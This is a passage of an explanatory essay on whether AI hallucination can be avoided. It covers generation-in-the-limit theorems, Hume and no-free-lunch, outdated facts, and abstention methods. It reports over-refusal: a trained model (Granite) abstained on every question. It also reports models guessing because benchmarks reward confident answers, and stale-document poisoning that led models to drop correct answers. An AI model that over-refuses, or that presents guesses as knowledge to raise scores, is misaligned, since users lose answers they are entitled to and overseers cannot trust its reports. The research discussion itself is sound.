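- For each whole number j, the language Lⱼ contains the numbers from 1 to j and all the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).
- L∞ contains every positive whole number.

Each of these languages lies inside the next, and all of them lie inside L∞. After the adversary reveals the numbers from 1 to 5, a learner that outputs 6 makes an error if the language is L₅. But 8, 16 and 32 belong to every candidate language, so a learner that outputs only new powers of two will never be wrong.

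Working out which language the adversary chose is much harder. If the adversary reveals 1 to 5 and then only powers of two, the learner must eventually guess L₅, because that may be the chosen language. The adversary can wait for this guess, reveal 6, and wait again until the learner guesses L₆. If this continues forever, the language is L∞ and the learner never settles on it. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language in this way is impossible in general, even for quite simple families of languages.

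Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable list of candidates, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their algorithm selects candidates that fit every string revealed so far and also lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. Simply adopting the first candidate that fits would fail if it contained the true language and other strings too, because no valid string could ever contradict it. The selected candidates form a chain, each lying inside the one before. The true language eventually joins this chain for good, and every later member lies inside it, so a learner that keeps moving along the chain eventually produces only valid strings.

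This result is encouraging for the standards of avoidance. A learner that nobody corrects can still stop making errors, although it can't detect when it has done so, and the theorem sets no limit on how long it will take.

### What breadth costs

The learner in the example achieves this by producing very little of the language. If the language is L∞, there are a million valid numbers up to one million, and only 20 of them are powers of two. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same tendency in their general algorithm, which first generates too broadly and makes errors, then limits its output to an ever sparser part of the language.

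Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that a sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. A generator has breadth if the strings it can produce eventually include every valid string it hasn't already seen. For any list of languages that a learner can't identify in Gold's sense, which includes most interesting lists, no generator can have breadth and also stop producing invalid strings. If one could, its range of possible outputs would eventually match the true language. A learner could then identify the language by comparing the candidates with that range, which contradicts the assumption that it can't.

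The original proof applies to generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. These include all models that write one token at a time, even when they call on other programs. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Charikar and Pabbaraju later removed this restriction. A generator that eventually stops changing still can't succeed even if the goal is relaxed to let it leave out any finite number of valid strings.

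If the learner also receives examples of invalid strings, labelled as such, it can achieve breadth without errors for every countable list. In the number example, learning that 5 is valid and 6 is invalid identifies L₅, the only candidate that contains 5 but not 6. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a theoretical argument for human feedback in post-training. The argument is reasonable, but the theorem assumes an endless supply of negative examples, whereas human reviewers can label only a tiny share of the false things a model might write.

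Breadth in this sense is also a severe requirement, because the learner must output essentially the whole language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a less demanding measure, due to Kleinberg and Wei, which is the share of the true language that the learner eventually outputs. For every countable list of candidate languages, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors and still outputs half of the true language. No algorithm can guarantee more, since the adversary can always reveal the other half first.

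In the number example, whenever the adversary reveals a new number that isn't a power of two, the learner outputs the smallest number that hasn't come up yet. Otherwise it outputs a new power of two. If the language is L₅, the adversary can prompt only a few smallest-number guesses, so the errors soon stop. If it is L∞, these guesses continue forever and cover about half of all numbers. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues this line of work by studying how much breadth a learner can guarantee in addition to eventual validity.

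### Error rates and deadlines

Panigrahi and colleagues also study learners that never stop making errors but make them at a limited rate. For any error rate above zero, such as 10%, they construct a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower. In the worst collection, an adversary can prevent the learner from ever producing a valid string. All these collections are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could include every language in them. Any collection of languages that computer programs can recognise is countable, because programs are finite texts that we can number. The result therefore has little bearing on worlds whose truths a program could check.

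Deadlines limit what a learner can guarantee, even for countable lists. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank the strings by importance or plausibility and give credit for a string only if the learner produces it by a certain step. They prove that for some lists, a learner that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee producing any positive share of the language on time, however late the deadlines are.

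The nested languages show why. Suppose the language is L∞ and smaller numbers have earlier deadlines. The adversary reveals the numbers from 1 to 5 and then only powers of two for a very long time. A learner that would eventually stop making errors if the language were L₅ must at some point stop trying 6, 7 and 9. The adversary waits until the learner stops, and then until the deadlines for a great many numbers have passed. It then reveals 6 and starts the next delay. The learner was right to be cautious given what it had seen, but its valid outputs come too late.

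Allowing a few errors solves the problem. Ganju and colleagues describe a learner that keeps making occasional guesses, at a rate that falls towards zero, and still covers half of the language on time. This works only if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. For example, if the number i is due by step i², the learner should have tried a good part of the first 1,000 numbers by step one million. If those guesses are wrong, the error rate is very roughly one in a thousand then, and about one in ten thousand by step 100 million. If the number i is due by step 3i, the guesses have to make up a fixed share of the output, and the error rate can't fall to zero.

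These results assume an adversary that times its delays to do the most damage, and a learner that must output something at every step and is never told when it is wrong. Real text has regularities that a learner can exploit, and real systems can abstain or ask. But abstaining wouldn't help the cautious learner in this game, because it gets no credit for a string it withholds until after the deadline.

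## What changes when the world is open and keeps changing?

The games and bounds described so far assume that the truth stays the same while a system learns it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's adversary can't switch languages halfway through, and Kalai and colleagues assume that users' questions resemble the training text. Bowen Xu, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that an AGI couldn't rely on such assumptions and would therefore hallucinate, whatever its design. He rejects the definition of hallucination as any error, which Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (a different Xu) used in their diagonal argument.

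### From finite experience to false generalisation

Bowen Xu's argument has five steps:

1. A language model is a mapping from input strings to output strings. Training adjusts the mapping to fit a finite set of examples.
2. The examples can't cover every input. No training text contains every sum of two whole numbers, for instance, so the model has to generalise.
3. Many mappings fit the same examples and disagree elsewhere. The examples alone don't show which mapping is better.
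4. A generalisation is safe only if the regularities in past data continue to hold.
5. An AGI can't count on that, because it has to work over unbounded space and time, on tasks that nobody fixed in advance. A machine exploring an unfamiliar planet can't expect conditions there to match those on Earth.

Bowen Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its own training data, much as many people misremember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Developers can correct these errors in principle because the training data are finite. In false generalisation, several conclusions fit past experience and the model adopts a wrong one, as people did when they inferred that the Earth was the centre of the universe. Xu holds that this type is inevitable in an open world.

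He doesn't count outdated knowledge as hallucination, as when a model has learned that the capital of China is Chang'an. This exclusion fits poorly with his argument, because a changing world is one of his main reasons for thinking that generalisations will fail, and many of the resulting errors will come from outdated knowledge.

### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

The claim that no finite past guarantees the future is much older than machine learning. David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a text of 1748, asked why the fact that bread has nourished us before should lead us to expect the same of the next loaf. Such an inference seems to assume that the future will resemble the past. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument as a dilemma:

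- Logic alone can't prove the assumption, because its denial involves no contradiction. Hume could imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt.
- Experience can't prove it either. The assumption may have worked well until now, but to conclude that it will go on working is to assume that the future will resemble the past.

*The Problems of Philosophy* (Russell, 1912) describes a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the man who feeds it, until he wrings its neck. (Bowen Xu tells the story about a turkey.) Russell wrote that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken. A chicken that knew why farmers keep chickens would have been better able to predict that the man would kill it.

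We can work out how confident the chicken should have been if we make some assumptions. Suppose an urn contains white and black balls in an unknown proportion, every proportion is equally likely at the start, and we put each ball back after drawing it. If w of the first N balls are white, the probability that the next one is white is (w + 1)/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 white balls in a row, it gives 101/102, or about 99%. A chicken that used this rule after 100 feedings would still have expected a meal that didn't come, but if it had claimed only to be 99% sure of that meal, it would not have presented a falsehood as knowledge.

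### Why two learners tie

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, gives Hume's problem a mathematical form. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds, found none of them tasty, and must predict whether the other two are.

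An inductive learner expects the pattern to continue, so it predicts that neither kind is tasty, while a contrarian learner predicts that both are. The table shows how many errors each makes in the four possible cases. It also includes a learner that abstains, which is not in the original example.

| Truth about the two untried kinds | Inductive learner | Contrarian | Learner that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
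| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, if all four cases are equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inductive learner and the contrarian tie, and so would any other learner that has to answer. The theorem extends this result to any number of cases. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, every learning method gets half of them wrong on average.

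Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorem uses a score of one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one, and need not hold for other scores. If there is no penalty for abstaining, the learner that abstains does best. If the penalty for abstaining is half the penalty for an error, all three learners tie. The theorem therefore shows only that a system forced to guess in such a world can do no better than chance, not that a system must give false answers.

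### Is our world like that?

The theorem also depends on treating every labelling as equally likely. In a world like that, we can't learn anything about a seventh bowl from six unpleasant ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier critic who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that most labellings have hardly any pattern. For example, 100 yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. Computer programs shorter than 80 bits can generate fewer than one in a million of them, so an average over all the sets is almost entirely an average over sets with hardly any pattern. Wolpert denied claiming that all learning methods are equivalent "in practice, in the real world", but he argued that anyone who favours one method has to justify assuming a world that suits it.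 Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must also justify his own assumption that all possibilities are equally likely, and that he hasn't done so.

Bowen Xu cites a related theorem about optimisation, the search for the best value of a function. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe when all search methods perform equally well on average across a set of equally likely functions. This happens only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always produces another function in the set. Real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if the heights on a map of a mountain range were shuffled, the map would no longer look like a landscape.

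Making predictions doesn't require knowing in advance which patterns the world contains. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that favours simple explanations and assumes only that the environment has some structure, though no program can carry it out exactly.

### "May be wrong" and "will be wrong"

Even without the no-free-lunch theorem, Hume's argument shows that a generalisation may turn out to be false. It doesn't show that some generalisation will.

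After 100 white balls have been drawn from the urn, Laplace's assumptions imply that the chance of the next 100 all being white is 101/201, or about 50%, and the chance that no black ball ever appears is zero. Suppose someone else starts with a 50% chance that every ball is white, and otherwise shares Laplace's assumptions. After the same 100 draws, this person should be about 99% sure that no black ball will ever appear. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they disagree about whether an exception is inevitable because they started with different assumptions about the urn.

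Bowen Xu's open-world assumption is that the future *may* not match the past. To show that errors are inevitable, he needs a stronger assumption, such as a minimum rate at which the world produces surprises. Suppose every definite answer has at least a one-in-a-million chance of being false, regardless of whether earlier answers were correct. A system that gives ten million answers then has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting them all right. This assumption is plausible for answers about football coaches and tax rules, but much less so for sums done by a calculator.

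The premise also applies only to definite answers. Bowen Xu accepts that a system can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know", but he objects that nobody wants a machine that only repeats what it has memorised. In his example, a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and x\*2 = x + x should be able to work out 1\*2.

This demand is fair, but it involves no induction. Replacing x with 1 turns 1\*2 into 1 + 1, which is 2, and no future event can make that false. Hume put arithmetic among the truths we can discover "by the mere operation of thought". A system could therefore refuse every question that requires a guess about the unobserved and still answer endless questions it had never seen. Bowen Xu could reply that a language model has to learn to carry out such steps from examples, and may learn badly. That is a reason to doubt language models, but he means his conclusion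 to cover every learning system.

A rover on an unfamiliar planet may have to decide whether a sheet of ice will bear its weight when it can't deduce the answer from known facts.

### What survives

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker version of the no-free-lunch theorem that doesn't treat all worlds as equally likely. For any method that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well, so every such method has a bias that suits some situations better than others. Many standard methods need assumptions from the user as well as data. Theorems can guarantee that these methods perform well relative to those assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

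*No Free Lunch* (2024) proves a similar result about models that generate text or other data. Even when a learner could choose a model that hardly ever hallucinates, it may end up with one that hallucinates all the time. Restricting its choice of models isn't enough to prevent this; the learner also needs assumptions about which statements are true. Suzuki and colleagues' proof that errors can be made negligible likewise assumes a closed world.

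No system can therefore certify in advance, from its experience alone, that its generalisations will hold. Majumdar adds, from the theory of computation, that no program, including an AI system itself, can correctly decide for every system whether that system is generally competent on a given distribution of tasks. A program could still certify some systems and decline to judge others.

A system that acts in an open world can't wait for certainty. Some bad decisions are very hard to avoid, but the system doesn't have to present a guess as knowledge. For example, a doctor whose patient has a high fever may have to choose a treatment before the test results arrive. The choice may turn out badly, but the doctor can still truthfully say, "I'm not sure what this is, but antibiotics are the safer option."

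### When the facts change

Current models often don't show that restraint when facts change. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open models on who held various posts, such as head of government or football coach, in particular years. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, one model named Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Bilić, who is not in the records of that post. The paper calls the first error stale recall and the second confabulation.

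In one study, common methods for detecting hallucinations, such as measuring how uncertain a model is, couldn't identify facts that had changed since training. The methods gave a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than an unchanged one between 49% and 57% of the time, when chance would be 50%. A system that abstains only when its confidence is low will therefore give many outdated answers.

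A detector trained to recognise changed facts from a model's internal activity did much better, scoring between 0.83 and 0.95. A model has no information from after its training, so the detector presumably detects signs that a fact was likely to change. A second detector usually distinguished recall of outdated facts from confabulation, although the two look alike to a user.

Looking things up can make a model's answers worse. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which an official position had changed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. Twelve models did almost perfectly on medical changes settled years before their training. On recent changes, GPT-4o got 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%, although the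 recent questions may also have been harder.

Ahmed and colleagues then showed models a single outdated document on questions they had answered correctly without help. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so the problem was that they also followed outdated ones. One Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers when it was only shown the outdated document, and 66% when the prompt told it to follow the document.

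A system can more easily account for outdated knowledge if it has the end date of its training data. Developers don't always disclose this date, so *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by testing models on recent events.

Tests also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the test sets it examined had outdated answers by July 2025. A model that gives the current answer to one of these questions is marked wrong, so some published error rates include true answers counted as errors.

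### New things and new requests

A model may also be asked about things that did not exist when it was trained. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, simulated this by inventing more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only those that did not occur in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Six widely used open models gave a substantive answer 16.2% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, but 33.4% when asked what it meant. The second question presupposes that the thing exists, and the models often answered as if it did.

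Gemma 3 answered as if invented concepts were real 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 7.3%, but models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Jung and Gonen found that invented concepts are a reasonable stand-in for rare ones. Invented concepts are a less exact stand-in for new ones. A disease that doctors identified last month is as absent from a model's training text as an invented disease. A model that has learned to reply "there is no such thing" will be wrong about the real disease, while "I don't recognise that name" is a safe reply to both.

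Sometimes a user's request changes even though the facts don't. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, with simulated users who revise their requests mid-conversation. Agents did worse in these conversations than in ones with the same number of turns but no revisions, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. They usually left out goals that the user had deleted. In tasks that involved calling software functions, a common mistake was putting the user's new value in the wrong place.

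Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, found that this sort of failure persists even when the model is given all the evidence it needs. Under that condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions about long conversations. In 16 of the failures, two AI judges agreed that it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human reviewers tended to blame outdated facts less often than the judges did, so 16 may be too high.

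### When the system changes the facts

An agent can also make its own beliefs false by acting on them. If it correctly believes that a bill is unpaid and then pays it, the belief becomes false, and an agent that fails to record the payment may pay again. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) warns that one hallucinated answer may set off a series of actions, and that resetting the agent's memory doesn't reverse a money transfer or restore a deleted message. Its proposed recovery method goes back through the agent's steps to find where they last matched the task, but sometimes a person still has to repair the damage before the agent can continue.

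Another approach is to have the agent look before acting. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) tests this in three simulated worlds where objects move, tools change state and routes open or close. The agent estimates how stale each of its beliefs is and can check the world before relying on one.

### What updating can and cannot do

Bowen Xu's remedy is for systems to keep adapting, and the evidence suggests this can help a good deal. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document but dated the question either while the document was valid or after it had lapsed. Changing the date alone changed the answers only a little. But when the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. However, somebody has to supply that information, and for a recent change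 it may not exist yet.

Fan and colleagues built a memory system that records which facts depend on which others. If a research team plans to hire five outside workers because it has 1,600 items to label, and the number of items then falls to 1,200, the system marks the hiring plan for rechecking. On their own test of revised facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 36.3% with this system, compared with 20.5% with the best other method, but it still got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong. The test also includes cases in which an earlier decision should stand, because a system can revise too much as well as too little.

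A system that updates regularly can limit how often it is out of date, if someone knows roughly how fast the facts change. Suppose a post changes hands at random, on average once every T days, and the system checks it every d days. If d is much smaller than T, the system's answer will be out of date about d/(2T) of the time. For a coaching job that changes hands every 500 days on average, checking every ten days keeps this to about 1%. This is a form of bounded error, but the bound fails if the rate of change suddenly rises, as it might for government posts during a revolution.

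A system can also date its claims. "The coach was Luis Enrique when I checked on 3 May" stays true after he leaves, while "the coach is Luis Enrique" becomes false. But the user may still need to know who the coach is today.

However often a system updates, it can learn of a change only after evidence of it appears, so it may already have given a false answer or acted on a false belief. Often this matters little, because the system can apologise and correct itself. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file because it wrongly believes there is a backup, learning the truth won't bring the file back.

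## How much can a system gain by saying that it does not know?

An agent that isn't sure whether a file has a backup can keep the file and ask. Abstaining can prevent a false answer or a harmful action, but it leaves a question unanswered or a job undone. In one idealised setting, a learner can avoid every error by abstaining, and we can calculate exactly how much it gives up by doing so.

### A learner that never errs

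Suppose a sorting machine rejects parcels above a certain weight. The limit is a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 8, but the learner doesn't know which. People ask it whether the machine will accept parcels of various weights. The learner treats each possible limit as a hypothesis and follows three rules:

1. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, give that answer.
2. If they disagree, say "I don't know".
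3. After abstaining, find out the correct answer and discard every hypothesis that got it wrong.

The learner never discards the true hypothesis, so when all the remaining hypotheses agree, they are right. After each abstention, the correct answer rules out at least one of the eight hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most seven times. It abstains seven times if the limit is 1 kg and people ask about parcels of 8 kg, 7 kg and so on down to 2 kg, because each answer then rules out only one hypothesis.

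*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes answering only when all remaining hypotheses agree as the central method in "knows what it knows" learning, a framework that Li and colleagues introduced in 2008. With N hypotheses, the learner abstains at most N − 1 times. El-Yaniv and Wiener's "perfect selective classification" (2010) also relies on unanimity, but the learner gets a batch of examples at the start and is judged by how many later cases it can answer.

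A learner that must always answer can choose the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses predict. Each error then rules out at least half of them. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) shows that, starting with N hypotheses, such a learner makes at most log₂ N errors. The limit is three errors for eight hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, it is 19, whereas the learner that never errs may have to abstain 999,999 times.

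Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) reports an earlier algorithm that, given N hypotheses, makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million hypotheses, this comes to 2,000 abstentions with one mistake and 300 with two. To see why one mistake helps, suppose the learner abstains only when at least 1,000 hypotheses support each answer, and otherwise follows the majority. Each abstention then removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so there are at most 1,000 abstentions. If the learner ever answers wrongly, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and it can avoid further mistakes by abstaining unless they all agree.

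The guarantee also weakens when the hypotheses assign probabilities to outcomes. If one hypothesis gives a 50% chance of rain and another 60%, no single day's weather can rule out either. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves that a learner with K such hypotheses can still keep its probability of ever failing below a chosen δ. With high probability, it then abstains a number of times at most proportional to (K/ε) ln(K/δ), where ε is the allowed prediction error.

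All these results assume that the correct hypothesis is on the learner's list. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops that assumption and so no longer promises that the learner will never be wrong. Nobody can guarantee that in an open world, where the correct hypothesis may be missing from the list. If the sorting machine also rejects parcels that are too wide, a learner that has settled on a limit of 5 kg will wrongly predict that a 2 kg parcel that is too wide will get through, because all its hypotheses ignore width and agree on the wrong answer.

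A longer list does not solve the problem by itself. The eight kinds of oatmeal in the example can be labelled as tasty or not in 256 ways. A learner that lists all 256 is sure to include the correct one. But for any kind it hasn't tried, half of the labellings that fit what it has seen say "tasty" and half say "not tasty", so it abstains on everything new. To generalise, it has to leave some labellings off the list, and the correct one may be among them.

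### Why models guess

Language models have a more mundane reason for not abstaining, which is that guessing can raise their test scores. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess that might be right is better than abstaining. Guessing someone's birthday at random, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

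Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why confabulation persists after post-training, since developers choose between models and training methods by their scores on such tests. Of the ten influential tests they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Even that test, WildBench, may reward guessing, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user but 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors.

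Training for reasoning may add to the problem. Ravikumar cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which such training made models an average of 24% worse at abstaining across two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues found in 2026 that training on mathematics problems alone made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available. Ravikumar attributes this to training that rewards a model for answering and never for declining.

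A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a tester should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t).

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) The table shows the expected score for answering at several confidence levels, compared with abstaining, which always scores zero.

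| Probability that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question itself. Otherwise, a model that guesses when uncertain may score best under one penalty and a model that abstains may score best under another, but neither is told which penalty applies.

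Without instructions about scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and its o4-mini answered 20.6%. When asked for their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it was withholding its guesses. Most of those guesses were wrong, since its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56.

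### What a simple check costs

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make models abstain. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether the answers are consistent. The system gives the user the first answer if they are and abstains if they aren't. The table shows the results per 100 SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The numbers of wrong answers were calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report with and without a one-point penalty.

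| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones. Most users would accept that trade, but all four models would score lower with the check if only correct answers counted.

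The models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Consistency is also an imperfect sign of truth. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave older OpenAI models ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other. A filter based partly on consistency let GPT-4o answer seven of them, because the model had consistently followed one source. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented those errors, but it also made GPT-4o refuse one of ten answerable questions. With so few questions, these figures only illustrate the two kinds of failure.

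### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also reward abstaining during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the usual four options. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only if p, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + r)/2. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

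| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% of the questions right. After training with the highest reward, it gave 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 20 fewer correct ones. Its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 32.5% to about 18%. Qwen lost far more correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided than GPT-5 did with the consistency check, although the questions were different and the test set had only about 100 of them.

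Granite stopped answering altogether. Abstaining every time scores 0.3 per question, whereas answering everything would score an average of −0.06, because Granite originally got only 46.8% right. Answering only the questions it was likely to get right would have scored higher still, but Granite didn't learn to do this in training.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite had the opposite failure and never abstained after training. It had almost never said "I don't know" before, and this kind of training can only reinforce responses that a model already sometimes produces. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of problems. Its wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, but its correct answers also fell, from 50% to 35%.

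### A second opinion on each answer

A different approach is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by testing Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, with confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

Their baseline was a calibrated threshold. They had the model judge whether its own proposed answer was true, converted that judgement into a probability using 500 questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability was above the threshold. For the learned selector, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 proposed answers, each labelled right or wrong, and calibrated it in the same way.

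The results below, for 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA test, are averaged over the two thresholds. The counts per 100 questions are calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

| Method | Coverage | Error rate when answering | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold in its prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45 | 34 |
| Calibrated threshold | 20.2% | 23.0% | 16 | 5 |
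| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26 | 4 |

The selector released many more correct answers than the calibrated threshold without releasing more wrong ones. Most of the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the baseline released only two answers out of 2,000. But compared with the model on its own, the selector released 19 fewer correct answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

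Training the model itself was less successful. Terven and colleagues ran four versions of the training three times each, and the differences between versions changed direction from run to run. The training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. One difficulty they identify is that when every response is an answer and none is "I don't know", a large penalty for wrong answers has the same effect as a small one, so the model doesn't learn how cautious to be.

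The selector also transferred badly to NQ-Open, a different set of questions. There, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored slightly below zero, the score for always abstaining. Some of those errors may not be real, since the automatic grading rejected correct answers that used unexpected wording. One annotator, working from labels that ChatGPT had proposed, checked 150 responses from both tests and found 40 such cases. Correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA and didn't show that answering was worthwhile on NQ-Open. A threshold that suits one set of questions may be wrong for another, which is a serious problem for a system that has to work in an open world.

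### How the decision is made inside a model

Models often have a usable signal that a question has no answer, but answer it anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from existing tests. Some had no known answer, and others lacked a document needed to answer them.

A model scores every possible first token of its response. Nguyen and colleagues compared the highest score for a token that begins an answer with the highest score for one that begins an admission such as "I don't know". The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or admit ignorance 97.6% of the time. On average, the answer token scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

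The researchers then looked for the parts of each model responsible for the decision to answer or abstain. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the components in each layer add to a running total. Typically about 5% of the components mattered to the decision. Those that push the total toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push it toward abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse it.

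Strengthening the late components isn't enough, because the models were both too willing to answer and bad at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied these components' output by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they abstained on rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

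A small additional network took the contributions of these components as separate inputs. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than a choice based on the models' own scores. It also cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two new sets of questions, the average gain was 6.9 points.

These results give some hope that models can abstain more without losing so many correct answers, but they apply only to questions that nobody could answer from the information available. The question about Kalai's birthday has an answer that many people know, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to questions of that kind.

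### Saying how sure

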